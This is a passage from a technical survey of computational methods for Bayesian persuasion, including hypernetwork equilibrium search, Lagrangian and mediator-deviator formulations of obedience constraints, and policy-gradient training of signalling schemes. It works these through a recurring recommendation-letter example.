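The upper piece is curved, and so is its edge. A DeLU network can only imitate the curve with many flat pieces.

Hossain and colleagues therefore let the activation pattern determine more than a bias. In their *discontinuous non-linear* (DNL) network, the lower part is an ordinary ReLU network that takes all the senders' schemes as input. Its activation pattern goes into a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Here it outputs all the weights and biases of the upper part, which turns the lower part's output into a predicted payoff. Schemes with the same lower activation pattern share an upper network, which can be non-linear within their region. A different pattern can produce a completely different upper network. The regions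 still have flat sides, so the network must approximate a curved edge such as $q_1q_2=1/2$ with straight segments.

### Local equilibria and the extra-gradient update

Since even one sender's best reply is NP-hard to compute, Hossain and colleagues look for a weaker kind of equilibrium. Let $J_j(\pi_j,\pi_{-j})$ be sender $j$'s payoff when it uses scheme $\pi_j$ and the others use $\pi_{-j}$. The schemes form an *ε-local Nash equilibrium* if, for every sender $j$,

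$$J_j(\pi_j,\pi_{-j})\ge J_j(\pi_j',\pi_{-j})\quad\text{for all } \pi_j' \text{ with } \|\pi_j'-\pi_j\|\le\varepsilon.$$

In their main experiments $\varepsilon$ is 0.005 and no probability may change by more than that.

Local equilibrium is a weak requirement. If both professors recommend 80 percent of weak students, the employer hires nobody and both professors earn 0. Neither can change that by moving their rate half a percentage point, so the schemes form a local equilibrium. Yet either professor could earn 2/3, the most that any scheme can yield, by lowering their rate to 62.5 percent.

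To find local equilibria, Hossain and colleagues train one network $f_j$ per sender and apply the *extra-gradient* method to the predictions. Each update takes a trial step, computes the gradients at the trial point, and uses them to take the real step from the original point:

$$\begin{aligned}
\pi_j^{t+1/2}&=p\big(\pi_j^{t}+\gamma\,\nabla_{\pi_j}f_j(\pi^{t})\big),\\
\pi_j^{t+1}&=p\big(\pi_j^{t}+\gamma\,\nabla_{\pi_j}f_j(\pi^{t+1/2})\big).
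\end{aligned}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the step size and $p$ turns the result back into valid probabilities. (Hossain and colleagues print minus signs, which would be correct for losses.)

The trial step matters when the players' interests conflict. Suppose one player chooses $x$ and gets $xy$, while the other chooses $y$ and gets $-xy$. The equilibrium is at (0, 0). From (1, 0) with a step size of 0.5, ordinary gradient steps move the players to (1, −0.5), which is farther from the equilibrium. If they use the gradients at that trial point to step from (1, 0), they reach (0.75, −0.5), which is closer, at a distance of 0.90.

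Extra-gradient doesn't address the drops in payoff, though. If the network reproduced the two professors' payoff perfectly, a step across $q_1q_2=1/2$ would leave the search stuck on a plateau, as with one professor. DeLU's search avoids this by staying inside one region at a time. Hossain and colleagues run their search from 300 random starting points, with 20 updates each, and keep the result with the highest *welfare*, the sum of the senders' payoffs.

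### Results with two, four and seven senders

Hossain and colleagues illustrated the network with a game that has two senders, two states, two signals and two actions. They trained each type of network on 500,000 random pairs of schemes. The DNL network reproduced both the jumps and the curved pieces of the payoff function. The ReLU network was inaccurate at the edges, and the DeLU network's pieces were flat.

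The main benchmark has 1,250 random games with two or four senders and between two and ten states, signals and actions. In the two-sender games, DNL predicted payoffs more accurately than the other two networks at every size. All three became less accurate with more states or actions and more accurate with more signals. The local equilibria found with DNL gave both senders higher average payoffs than those found with the other networks, and typically higher payoffs than the full-disclosure equilibrium. With four senders, DNL again gave the highest welfare.

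Beating full disclosure is not surprising, since that equilibrium is best for the receiver. Hossain and colleagues give an example with four states that have probabilities 0.15, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.35. The receiver wants to match its action to the state, and the two senders want actions 1 and 3 respectively. Full disclosure gives each sender 0.15. Each can double that by pooling the state in which its action is right with three sevenths of the neighbouring state, much as the prosecutor does with guilty and innocent defendants. (After a pooled signal all four actions tie, so the example depends on favourable tie-breaking.)

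Three further tests use more realistic scenarios. In the first, seven firms advertise products of high or low quality to a consumer who buys at most one. In the second, two firms sell products with different prices and qualities. In the third, Uber and Lyft each try to steer a driver towards one of their four orders. The average welfare over 20 random instances, with 95 percent confidence intervals, was:

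| Scenario | ReLU | DeLU | DNL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven firms advertising quality | 0.498 ± 0.004 | 0.599 ± 0.003 | 0.699 ± 0.003 |
| Two firms, varied prices | 0.407 ± 0.176 | 0.467 ± 0.179 | 0.526 ± 0.004 |
| Uber and Lyft | 3.216 ± 0.790 | 3.783 ± 0.894 | 4.344 ± 0.885 |

The intervals overlap in the last two scenarios, so the advertising result is the clearest.

In that scenario a firm gets 1 if the consumer buys from it and 0 otherwise, so welfare is the probability of a purchase. DNL's 0.699 means that the consumer buys nothing 30 percent of the time. Hossain and colleagues report neither the prior nor the welfare under full disclosure. If the seven qualities are independent and we ignore the small random variation in the consumer's tastes, full disclosure leads to a purchase whenever at least one product is good. Welfare under full disclosure would then be 0.699 if each product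 had a 16 percent chance of being good, and 0.992 if each had a 50 percent chance. DNL clearly beats the other two networks here, but it may still do worse than full disclosure.

Economic theory also suggests that seven firms should reveal a lot. The advertising scenario comes from *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), which finds that more competition tends to increase the information revealed, although its senders can correlate their signals. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) studies senders who each disclose the quality of their own proposal. Each sender reveals more as the number of senders grows, approaching full disclosure in the limit.

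### How much the experiments prove

The random games may leave little room for persuasion. Hossain and colleagues draw a normally distributed number with variance 100 for each state and apply a softmax to get the prior. In about three quarters of two-state games, this gives one state a probability above 99 percent. In those games, a sender can raise the receiver's belief in the other state to 1/2 at most 2 percent of the time. A minority of games may therefore account for most of the differences.

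Network size may explain part of DNL's advantage in accuracy. All three networks have three hidden layers of 64 units, but DNL also has a hypernetwork. In the two-sender illustration, the ReLU network has about 9,000 trainable weights, and DNL has about 280,000 if its hypernetwork is fully connected. A comparison with a ReLU network of similar size would show how much of the improvement comes from DNL's ability to represent jumps.

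The number of samples is another concern. The illustration has only four free probabilities, so 500,000 samples are about as many as the points in a grid with 27 values for each probability. The largest benchmark games have 360 free probabilities and only 50,000 samples, while a grid with just two values for each would need more than $10^{108}$ points. A network can interpolate where the payoff is smooth, but it needs samples near a discontinuity to locate it. Wang and colleagues note that learning a nearly optimal contract can take exponentially many samples in the worst case.

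The experiments also do not show that the results are local equilibria. Hossain and colleagues test up to 10,000 random small deviations per sender and accept the schemes if none is profitable. This test works well in the middle of a linear piece, where about half of all directions improve the payoff unless the slope is zero. But good schemes tend to lie on decision boundaries, where a profitable deviation may have to keep many posteriors on the right side of these boundaries at once. If twenty independent conditions each rule out half of the directions, 10,000 random deviations have about a 1 percent chance of including a profitable one.

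For a single sender, a linear program could replace this random check wherever no small deviation changes the receiver's actions. Where the receiver is nearly indifferent between actions, the check would need a separate linear program for each combination of the receiver's responses. Certifying a full equilibrium is probably harder. Hossain and colleagues conjecture that checking one is co-NP-hard, which would rule out a fast general test unless P = NP. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) describes Hossain and colleagues' networks as a heuristic way to compute equilibria.

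### Other approaches since 2024

Ideas from some later work could improve the method. *Learning piecewise-smooth dynamical systems* (2026) builds the jump into each unit, which outputs $\max(0,x)$, plus an adjustable constant when $x\ge0$. This needs no hypernetwork, but the paper applies it to physical-style systems that change over time, not to games. *DiffNash* (2026) uses generative diffusion models to represent players' strategies and searches for equilibria in games with many continuous choices. It covers only two players, and its test games involve competing producers, forest protection and the division of forces between battlefields.

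A single sender facing a fixed rival may not need to fit a network. The outside source in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* acts like a second sender who never changes its scheme. The paper's algorithm locates the decision boundaries by binary search, then keeps the posterior of every signal, except one that is rarely used, at a safe distance from them. In the letter example, ten trials that each halve the remaining range would locate the drop to within 0.001.

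Exact answers are also possible in games with more structure. In *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (2026), two senders with opposite aims commit one after the other, and each has a limited capacity for sending reports. The second sender's best reply has a simple formula. That sender uses just enough capacity on the unfavourable state to keep the receiver following the reports, and the rest on the favourable state. If the capacity is too small for that, the sender stays silent.

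*Algorithmic Information Design for Searchers with Uncertain Alternatives* (2026) certifies symmetric equilibria among senders who each control one item that a buyer must pay to inspect. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) changes the game by letting the receiver commit to a rule for responding to its beliefs. Under suitable rules, truthful signalling is an equilibrium for every prior that gives each state positive probability, even though each sender sees only its own part of the state.

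## Enforcing obedience with penalties, multipliers and a zero-sum game

The gradient and network methods described so far let the receiver respond to the scheme, so the sender's payoff drops wherever the response changes. With direct schemes, we can instead assume that the receiver follows every recommendation and penalize the sender whenever the scheme violates an obedience constraint.

### A fixed penalty

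Suppose again that the professor recommends every strong student and a fraction $q$ of the weak ones. If the employer obeys, the professor earns $\tfrac13+\tfrac23q$ and the employer expects $\tfrac13-\tfrac23q$, which must be at least 0. With a penalty weight $w$, the professor's objective becomes

$$P_w(q)=\tfrac13+\tfrac23q-w\max\!\big(0,\ \tfrac23q-\tfrac13\big).$$

The objective has slope $\tfrac23$ below $q=1/2$ and $\tfrac23(1-w)$ above it. If $w<1$, the objective keeps rising and is highest at $q=1$, where a real employer hires nobody. If $w>1$, the maximum is at $q=1/2$. If $w=1$, every $q$ from $1/2$ to $1$ is optimal.

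The threshold is 1 because each extra weak student the employer hires raises the professor's payoff by 1 and lowers the employer's by 1. If the employer's payoffs were ten times smaller, the threshold would be 10. The right weight therefore depends on the problem, and the sender usually doesn't know it in advance.

Unlike the softmax response, a large enough penalty does not move the optimum. It also lets the search recover after overshooting. With $w=2$ and a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent from $q=0$ reaches 0.467 after seven steps and 0.533 after eight, which is where the direct search got stuck. With the penalty, the slope at 0.533 is $-\tfrac23$, so the ninth step returns to 0.467. The search then alternates between the two values until we shrink the steps. A very large weight makes the swings larger. With $w=10$, the ninth step would return $q$ to 0.

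Squaring the violation removes the kink at $q=1/2$ but moves the best $q$ to $\tfrac12+\tfrac{3}{4w}$. Even at $w=100$ this is 0.5075, still above $1/2$, so the employer hires nobody.

### The multiplier and the bound it proves

A *Lagrange multiplier* is a price on a constraint that works in both directions. It charges the sender for a violation and also pays the sender for slack. With a multiplier $\lambda_{aa'}\ge0$ for each obedience constraint, the linear program's objective turns into the *Lagrangian*

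$$L(\varphi,\lambda)=\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)\sum_a\varphi(a\mid\theta)\Big[v(a,\theta)+\sum_{a'\ne a}\lambda_{aa'}\big(u(a,\theta)-u(a',\theta)\big)\Big].$$

A persuasive scheme has no violations, so its Lagrangian is at least as high as the sender's payoff. The largest value of $L$ over all schemes is therefore an upper bound on what any persuasive scheme can earn. That largest value is easy to write down, because the best choice in each state is the action with the highest bracket:

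$$D(\lambda)=\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)\max_a\Big[v(a,\theta)+\sum_{a'\ne a}\lambda_{aa'}\big(u(a,\theta)-u(a',\theta)\big)\Big].$$

In the letter example, only the constraint on "hire" matters, so we give the other one a multiplier of 0. Recommending a strong student is then worth $1+\lambda$, recommending a weak one is worth $1-\lambda$, and recommending nobody is worth 0. The bound is

$$D(\lambda)=\tfrac13(1+\lambda)+\tfrac23\max(0,\,1-\lambda).$$

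The bound falls from 1 at $\lambda=0$ to 2/3 at $\lambda=1$ and then rises. No persuasive scheme can therefore earn the professor more than 2/3, and $q=1/2$ is optimal because it earns exactly that. The multiplier that gives the lowest bound is called the *dual multiplier*, and here it is 1. Other multipliers give valid but weaker bounds, such as 0.73 at $\lambda=0.8$. The dual multiplier is also an exchange rate between the employer's and professor's payoffs, so if the employer would tolerate an expected loss of 0.01, the professor could earn 0.01 more.

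A problem with $n$ actions has $n(n-1)$ multipliers, however many states there are. The problem with twenty stocks and 3.5 billion states has 380, and once their values are known, the bracket can be evaluated for each state as it comes up. But the multipliers don't fully determine the scheme. At $\lambda=1$, recommending a weak student is worth exactly 0, the same as not recommending one, so every $q$ maximises the Lagrangian and the value 1/2 has to be found some other way.

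### Letting an opponent set the price

We can find the scheme and the multipliers together by treating the problem as a game. The sender chooses $\varphi$ to raise $L$, and an opponent chooses $\lambda\ge0$ to lower it. The opponent does this by raising the price of any constraint that the scheme violates and lowering the price of any constraint with slack. In the letter example, gradient steps of size $\alpha$ for both sides are

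$$q\leftarrow q+\tfrac23\alpha\,(1-\lambda),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\tfrac23\alpha\,\big(q-\tfrac12\big),$$

with $q$ kept between 0 and 1 and $\lambda$ kept at or above 0.

The Lagrangian is linear in the scheme for fixed multipliers and linear in the multipliers for a fixed scheme. A linear function on a convex set has no false local optima, so if neither player can gain from a small change, neither can gain from a large one. The Lagrangian also removes the plateau where a direct search gets stuck recommending half of all students regardless of quality. Its slope with respect to recommending strong students is $(1+\lambda)/3$, which is positive for every $\lambda \ge 0$. The two signals also cannot swap meanings, because the constraints tie "recommend" to hiring.

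Plain gradient steps still fail because they spiral away from the solution. At $q=0.4$ and $\lambda=1$, the constraint has slack, so $\lambda$ falls, and the professor responds by recommending more weak students. By the time $q$ reaches 1/2, $\lambda$ is below 1, so $q$ keeps rising. Then $\lambda$ climbs past 1, and $q$ falls and overshoots in the other direction. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by $1+(2\alpha/3)^2$. With $\alpha=0.1$, a lap around the solution takes about 94 steps and ends 23 percent farther out than it began. After about 750 steps, $q$ hits its limit of 0.

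The *average* of $q$ behaves much better. Adding up the price updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\bar q-\tfrac12=\frac{3(\lambda_T-\lambda_0)}{2\alpha T},$$

as long as the price never hits 0. In this example the price stays between about 0.4 and 1.6, so after 1,000 steps the average is within 0.01 of 1/2, even though $q$ itself is swinging across its whole range.

The general argument uses regret, the payoff a side has lost relative to the best single choice in hindsight. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its average regret per round tends to zero. If both sides use such an algorithm, neither could gain more than the sum of their average regrets by deviating from the average scheme and average prices.

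*Optimistic* updates stop the circling itself. They replace the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t-g_{t-1}$, which estimates the next gradient by assuming that the other side will keep moving as it just did. The effect is similar to that of the extra-gradient method, without the trial step. With the same start and step size as before, each lap ends 19 percent closer to the solution. With a step size of 0.5, the distance falls from 0.1 to about 0.0001 in 100 steps.

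Both methods only approach $q=1/2$, and they may do so from the side where the employer hires nobody. Mixing in a little full disclosure fixes this with little loss of payoff. For example, a scheme with $q=0.51$ that is replaced by full disclosure 2 percent of the time has an effective $q$ of 0.4998 and a payoff of 0.6665.

### When a neural network represents the scheme

If a neural network outputs the scheme, the Lagrangian is still linear in the probabilities but not in the network's weights, so the argument against false local optima and the convergence guarantee for gradient steps no longer apply. Averaging is also harder, because a network with averaged weights does not output the average scheme. The sender would have to save networks from many rounds and draw one at random for each state, without telling the receiver which. The upper bound $D(\lambda)$ still holds, since it is valid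 for any nonnegative multipliers, however the sender found them.

Learned multipliers are common in deep learning. *Learning Hard Optimization Problems* (2021) describes the usual method, which alternates between training the network on its ordinary loss plus each constraint violation times its multiplier, and raising the multipliers according to the violations that remain. *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (2020) reports that this method greatly reduced violations in tests on energy networks.

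Ravindranath, Jiang and Parkes (2023), in *Data Market Design through Deep Learning*, apply the idea to obedience constraints. Their seller designs signalling schemes and prices for buyers who need information to make a decision. With several buyers, the training loss includes

$$\lambda_i R_i+\zeta_i R_i^2,$$

where $R_i$ is buyer $i$'s average gain from the best combination of lying about its type and disobeying the recommendation. This is an *augmented Lagrangian*. The linear term corrects the bias of a squared penalty: in the letter example, once $\lambda$ has reached 1, the best $q$ is exactly 1/2 for any positive $\zeta$. The networks almost exactly reproduced the known optimal designs, but with several buyers they satisfy the constraints only approximately.

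With one buyer, Ravindranath and colleagues get exact obedience by relabelling each signal with the buyer's best response to it. Suppose a buyer wants to choose the action that matches the state, the two possible states have probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and a scheme recommends the right action 10 percent of the time in the first state and 20 percent in the second. Obeying would be right only 17 percent of the time, so the buyer does the opposite and is right 83 percent of the time. Swapping the labels makes the scheme obedient without making anyone worse off.

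This trick doesn't help the professor, because relabelling the scheme with $q=0.51$ produces letters that always say "reject", which gives a payoff of 0. But a data seller can charge for the information's value to the buyer, which changes continuously with the scheme.

### The mediator and the deviator

*Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) gives the most general version of the two-player idea. (An *extensive-form* game is written as a tree of moves, and in a *zero-sum* game one side's gain is the other's loss.) The original game has a *mediator*, who commits to a strategy and can exchange messages with the players. Each player has a *direct* strategy, such as obeying recommendations or reporting truthfully. The mediator looks for its best strategy among those where no player can gain by deviating alone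 from the direct strategy. In persuasion, the mediator is the sender and the direct strategy is obedience.

Their reduction replaces the players with a single *deviator*. For one receiver and a fixed price $\lambda$, it works as follows:

1. A fair coin decides whether the receiver must obey or the deviator acts in its place. The mediator doesn't see the result.
2. Nature draws the state, and the mediator sees it and recommends an action.
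3. An obedient receiver takes that action. A deviator takes any action it likes.
4. The mediator gets $2v+2\lambda u$ if the receiver had to obey and $-2\lambda u$ if the deviator acted. The deviator gets the opposite amount.

On average, the mediator receives the sender's payoff under obedience minus $\lambda$ times whatever the receiver could gain by disobeying. This is the same as the fixed penalty, except that the deviator finds the violation. Zhang and colleagues prove that there is always a finite *critical multiplier*, and that for any $\lambda$ above it, the mediator's optimal strategies in the zero-sum game are exactly the optimal ones in the original problem. In the letter example, the critical multiplier is 1. At $\lambda=2$, the deviator's equilibrium strategy is to reject half of the recommended students, which makes the effective multiplier 1.

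The critical multiplier can be very large, and halving the receiver's payoffs doubles it. Because its value is generally unknown, the convergence guarantee uses a multiplier $\lambda$ that grows with the number of rounds $T$. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the obedience violation, roughly as $1/\lambda$, but it also scales up the payoffs, which raises the average regret to about $\lambda/\sqrt T$. Setting $\lambda=T^{1/4}$ balances the two, and the average strategy's error then shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, so reducing the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Optimistic updates improve the rate to $T^{-1/2}$, which lowers that factor to 100. The last strategy also has a guarantee of $T^{-1/4}$, without averaging.

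Large multipliers make the rewards vary widely, and deep reinforcement learning then rarely solves the game precisely enough. Zhang and colleagues therefore give a second version that only determines whether the mediator can earn at least some threshold $\tau$. The deviator chooses between testing the mediator's payoff against $\tau$ and testing obedience. If all payoffs in the original game lie between 0 and 1, those in the new one lie between −2 and 2. The new game's value is 0 if $\tau$ is achievable and negative otherwise, so a binary search over $\tau$ finds the optimum.

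For the professor, $\tau=0.5$ gives 0 and $\tau=0.75$ gives −0.042, so the answer lies between them. The values get closer to 0 as the search narrows, with −0.010 at $\tau=0.6875$. If each game is solved to precision $\varepsilon$, the resulting strategy earns at least the optimum minus $2\varepsilon$ under obedience, and no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. This does not guarantee that the strategy is persuasive, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the mediator's payoff in an approximate equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from its payoff in an exact one.

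### What the experiments cover

The main benchmark compares the fixed-payoff-tree version, in which the learner stores every probability in a table, with linear programming on 23 games and seven kinds of equilibrium. The kind closest to persuasion is the *extensive-form correlated equilibrium*, in which the mediator recommends moves one at a time and players must want to obey. These are some of the times needed to get within 1 percent of the payoff range, with a limit of one hour:

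| Game | Nodes in the tree | Linear program | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, three players | 1,501 | 57 s | 0.55 s |
| Leduc poker, three players | 12,688 | 21 min 25 s | 6.8 s |
| Liar's dice, three-sided | 27,622 | over 1 h | over 1 h |
| Battleship | 254,239 | 3 min 40 s | 45 s |
| Bridge endgame | 910,737 | over 1 h | 13 s |

Learning was usually faster, often by a factor of more than ten. The times are the best over several settings of the algorithm, so they exclude the time spent tuning it. The ranking hardly changed at a tolerance of 0.1 percent.

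The deep-learning experiment was on auction design. The tabular method can solve a small auction in which two bidders, each with a budget of 1, compete over two rounds. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), a deep method that repeatedly trains a new best response to the opponent's current mix of strategies, found nearly the same solution. In a four-round auction too big for the tabular method, PSRO found a mechanism with revenue of about 1.1, while no second-price auction earned more than 1. These results used the threshold version, and PSRO failed with the large multiplier. Because trained best responses are only approximate, a deviator may have missed some profitable deviations in the larger auction.

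None of these experiments is about information design. The mediator in the benchmark games coordinates the players or collects reports from them, and has no private information of its own to disclose. The auctions test truthful bidding. Bayesian persuasion appears only in an appendix, in a list of problems the framework covers. The theorems apply to it, but the speed-ups come from large game trees rather than one-step problems.

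### Later work

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) uses the same Lagrangian when the mediator doesn't know the players' payoffs and has to estimate them during play. The paper caps the multiplier at $\lambda$. Let $a$ be the average regrets plus twice the average error in the estimated gains from deviating. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the average scheme earns at least the optimum minus $\lambda a$ under obedience, and no player can gain more than $1/\lambda+a$ by disobeying. At $a=0.01$, a cap of 10 limits the payoff loss to 0.1 and the gain from disobeying to 0.11. Raising the cap to 100 would lower the limit on the gain to 0.02, but the limit on the loss would rise to 1, the full range of payoffs, and so guarantee nothing. The experiments use a stag hunt and Kuhn poker, so they don't cover persuasion either.

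*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats persuasion problems, including the recommendation letter, as mediator games. Language models play the professor and the employer, their strategies are prompts, and a version of PSRO searches for better prompts for both sides. The method uses the mediator framework from the same line of work but not the zero-sum reduction, since the employer plays for its own payoff. To imitate commitment, the employer's prompt includes the parts of the professor's prompt that shape the letters. Li and colleagues report that the method reproduces the classic results when a language model scores each letter's support for the student and the program rounds the score to yes or no.

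They also turn obedience into a penalty, which they estimate from the current state and one alternative action because summing over all possible texts is impossible. In the professor example, hiring a weak student always leaves the employer 1 worse off than rejecting one. If the program penalizes each such hire without offsetting the gains from hiring strong students, the professor's objective becomes $\tfrac13+\tfrac23(1-w)q$. Any weight $w$ above 1 then drives $q$ to 0, which is full disclosure, and the professor gets 1/3 instead of 2/3. To avoid this, the program has to average the employer's gain from hiring over the recommended students first and apply a penalty only if that average is negative.

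## Training signalling schemes by policy-gradient reinforcement learning

A sender can use reinforcement learning to improve its scheme from experience alone. The receiver can also be a learner that starts with no information about what the signals mean. Lin and colleagues built a framework for this case.

### Markov signalling games

Their *Markov signalling game* repeats the following steps, with $t$ counting the rounds:

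1. The sender observes the state $\theta_t$, and the receiver sees only a part of it, $o_t$.
2. The sender draws a signal $\sigma_t$ from its scheme $\varphi_\eta(\sigma\mid\theta_t,o_t)$, where $\eta$ stands for the weights of a neural network.
3. The receiver draws an action $a_t$ from its policy $\pi_\omega(a\mid o_t,\sigma_t)$, where $\omega$ stands for the weights of a second network.
4. The sender gets $v(a_t,\theta_t)$, the receiver gets $u(a_t,\theta_t)$, and the next state depends at random on $\theta_t$ and $a_t$.

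Signals affect payoffs and later states only through the receiver's actions. Each side maximises its own total payoff, with later rounds discounted by a factor $\gamma$. Neither side needs to know how states evolve, whereas planning methods for multi-step persuasion start from known or estimated dynamics. The letter example is the special case with one round and no $o_t$.

The receiver faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the signal is part of its observation. The sender has a harder problem because the sender's payoff depends on the receiver's policy, which changes during training.

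### The signalling gradient

In a game with one round, the sender's expected payoff is

$$J(\eta)=\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)\sum_\sigma\varphi_\eta(\sigma\mid\theta)\sum_a\pi_\omega(a\mid\sigma)\,v(a,\theta).$$

Suppose that both $\varphi_\eta$ and $\pi_\omega$ may depend on $\eta$. The product rule, together with the identity $\nabla f=f\,\nabla\log f$, gives

$$\nabla_\eta J=\mathbb E\Big[v(a,\theta)\big(\nabla_\eta\log\varphi_\eta(\sigma\mid\theta)+\nabla_\eta\log\pi_\omega(a\mid\sigma)\big)\Big].$$

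This is the *signalling gradient*. With many rounds, $v(a,\theta)$ becomes $W_v(\theta,a)$, the sender's expected discounted total after action $a$ in state $\theta$. Lin and colleagues derive this version by writing the value of a state as the current payoff plus the discounted value of the next state, then differentiating. The gradient at each state is a term like the one above plus the gradient at the next state. Expanding this repeatedly gives an average of these terms over all the states the game visits.

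The first term makes signals more likely if high payoffs tend to follow them. The second is meant to capture how the sender's weights affect the receiver's choice of action. Treating the signal as an ordinary action gives only the first term, and Lin and colleagues call the resulting gradient estimate biased.

Whether an ordinary policy gradient is biased depends on the receiver. The gradient averages over the receiver's current responses, so it accounts for the action each signal leads to and omits only changes in those responses. If the receiver's policy is fixed and the signals are plain labels, $\pi_\omega(a\mid\sigma)$ doesn't depend on $\eta$, so the second term is zero and the ordinary gradient is correct.

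The letter example shows what goes missing when the receiver learns. Let the professor recommend every strong student and a fraction $q$ of the weak ones, and let the employer hire recommended students with probability $h$ and nobody else. The professor's payoff is $\tfrac13(1+2q)h$, and its slope is

$$\frac{dJ}{dq}=\tfrac23\,h+\tfrac13(1+2q)\,\frac{dh}{dq}.$$

The ordinary gradient is $\tfrac23h$. The rest is the loss from making recommendations less convincing, which appears only as the employer relearns how much to trust a recommendation.

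Lin and colleagues note in an appendix that the sender's weights can affect the receiver's policy in two ways. The first is through the signal itself, if the signal varies smoothly with $\eta$. For this they use Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces a sampled label with a differentiable blend of labels. The second is through $\omega$, because current signals change what the receiver learns. They leave that derivative, which is the $dh/dq$ of the letter example, for future work.

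The part of the gradient that passes through the signal largely repeats the first term. Suppose the signal is a number $\sigma$ between 0 and 1 and the employer hires with probability $h\sigma$. Raising the average signal for weak students then raises the professor's payoff at the rate $\tfrac23h$, which the first term already measures. Adding the two parts gives $\tfrac43h$, which doubles the step without changing its direction. Neither part accounts for the employer's resulting loss of trust in the letters.

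### How learning ends in ignored signals

Without that warning, the professor recommends too many students. Suppose both sides follow their own payoff gradients at the same speed, starting from honest letters ($q=0$) and a trusting employer ($h=1$). The professor's slope is $\tfrac23h$, which is never negative, and the employer's is $\tfrac13(1-2q)$. So $h$ stays at 1 until $q$ passes 1/2, and has fallen only to 0.87 when $q$ reaches 1. It then falls steadily to 0, and the professor's slope falls to 0 with it.

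Neither side can escape this outcome alone. The employer has no reason to read letters that carry no information, and the professor can't influence an employer who doesn't read them by changing what they say. Training can also lead directly to this outcome. Lin and colleagues point out that an untrained sender's signals are close to random, so the receiver may learn to ignore them before the sender has learned anything.

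### Extended obedience constraints

To prevent the collapse, Lin and colleagues penalise signals that the receiver would do better to treat differently. Their *extended obedience constraints* require, for every pair of signals $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$,

$$C(\sigma,\sigma')=\sum_\theta d(\theta)\,\varphi_\eta(\sigma\mid\theta)\sum_a\big[\pi_\omega(a\mid\sigma)-\pi_\omega(a\mid\sigma')\big]\,W_u(\theta,a)\ \ge\ 0.$$

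Here $d(\theta)$ is how often the game visits state $\theta$, and $W_u$ is the receiver's counterpart of $W_v$. After seeing $\sigma$, the receiver must do at least as well with its usual response to $\sigma$ as with its usual response to $\sigma'$. If each signal recommends an action and the receiver always obeys, this condition is the ordinary obedience constraint.

The extended version lets signals be free labels instead of recommendations. Lin and colleagues argue that a learning receiver either follows recommendations completely or ignores them, and that a sender learning by trial and error will sometimes give bad ones. With more signals than actions, several signals can come to mean the same thing, so a mistake with one of them does less damage. Duboscq and de Gournay found a similar benefit from extra signals in gradient search.

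In the letter example, let $h_1$ and $h_0$ be the employer's hiring probabilities after "recommend" and "reject". The constraint on "recommend" is

$$\tfrac13\,(h_1-h_0)(1-2q)\ge0,$$

which means $q\le1/2$ as long as the employer responds to the letters in the intended way. But if $h_1=h_0$, every scheme satisfies it. The constraints compare only responses that the receiver currently gives to some signal, so they cannot detect that an employer who hires everybody should hire nobody. Nor do they pull the learners out of the collapse once the employer ignores the letters. They have to act earlier.

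For each constraint, the sender's update adds $\lambda\,\nabla_\eta\min(0,\hat C)$ to the signalling gradient, where $\hat C$ is the constraint value estimated from samples and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. Because the penalty is fixed, $\lambda$ must exceed a threshold that depends on the problem. Lin and colleagues also tried adjusting $\lambda$ during training, but fixed values performed better.

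The estimated gradient of $C$ is biased because the program differentiates only $\varphi_\eta(\sigma\mid\theta)$. It treats the state frequencies $d(\theta)$ as constants, although a new scheme changes the receiver's actions and therefore which states occur. It also holds the receiver's policy and future payoffs fixed. Ignoring changes in $d(\theta)$ causes no error in the letter task, where the prior fixes how often each kind of student appears. In a long game, the estimate can be wrong about which signals will cause violations later.

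### The letter task and the grid task

Lin and colleagues compared five training methods, using at least 15 random seeds for each curve and including the seeds that failed. Four were the ordinary policy gradient and the signalling gradient, each with and without obedience constraints. The fifth was DIAL, a 2016 method for training agents that share a goal. It passes gradients from the receiver's payoff estimates back to the sender and ignores the sender's own reward.

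In the letter task, the methods settled on three different outcomes, which have the following theoretical payoffs:

| Training method | Outcome | Professor's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient or signalling gradient, no constraints | Employer ignores the letters | 0 | 0 |
| DIAL | Honest letters | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Either gradient with obedience constraints | Close to the sender's optimum | just under 2/3 | just above 0 |

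The constraints determined the result here, and the choice of gradient did not affect it. Lin and colleagues expected the two gradients to perform alike because the task has no connected sequence of states. The double counting described above would also make them perform alike. DIAL's honest signalling is also unsurprising, since full disclosure gives the employer its highest possible payoff.

The meaning of the signals varied with the seed. Some professors learned to send 1 for a strong student and others to send 0. Each employer learned its own partner's code, which may not work with a professor from another run. If an employer who hires after 1 meets a professor who sends 0 for all of the strong students and half of the weak ones, it hires only the other half of the weak students and loses 1/3 on average.

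The professor also became more honest as the penalty weight $\lambda$ increased, until honesty levelled off at a high value above about $\lambda=3.75$. Lin and colleagues measure honesty as the difference between the probabilities of sending signal 1 for strong and for weak students, which is 1 under full disclosure and 0.5 at the professor's optimum. An exact penalty would leave the optimum at $q=1/2$ for any $\lambda$ above 1. Sampling noise may explain the difference, because the penalty applies to estimated violations, which can occur even when a scheme satisfies the true constraint, and a heavier weight then pushes the professor further from the boundary. At $q=0.4$ with a trusting employer, for example, about 16 percent of random batches of 100 students would show a violation.

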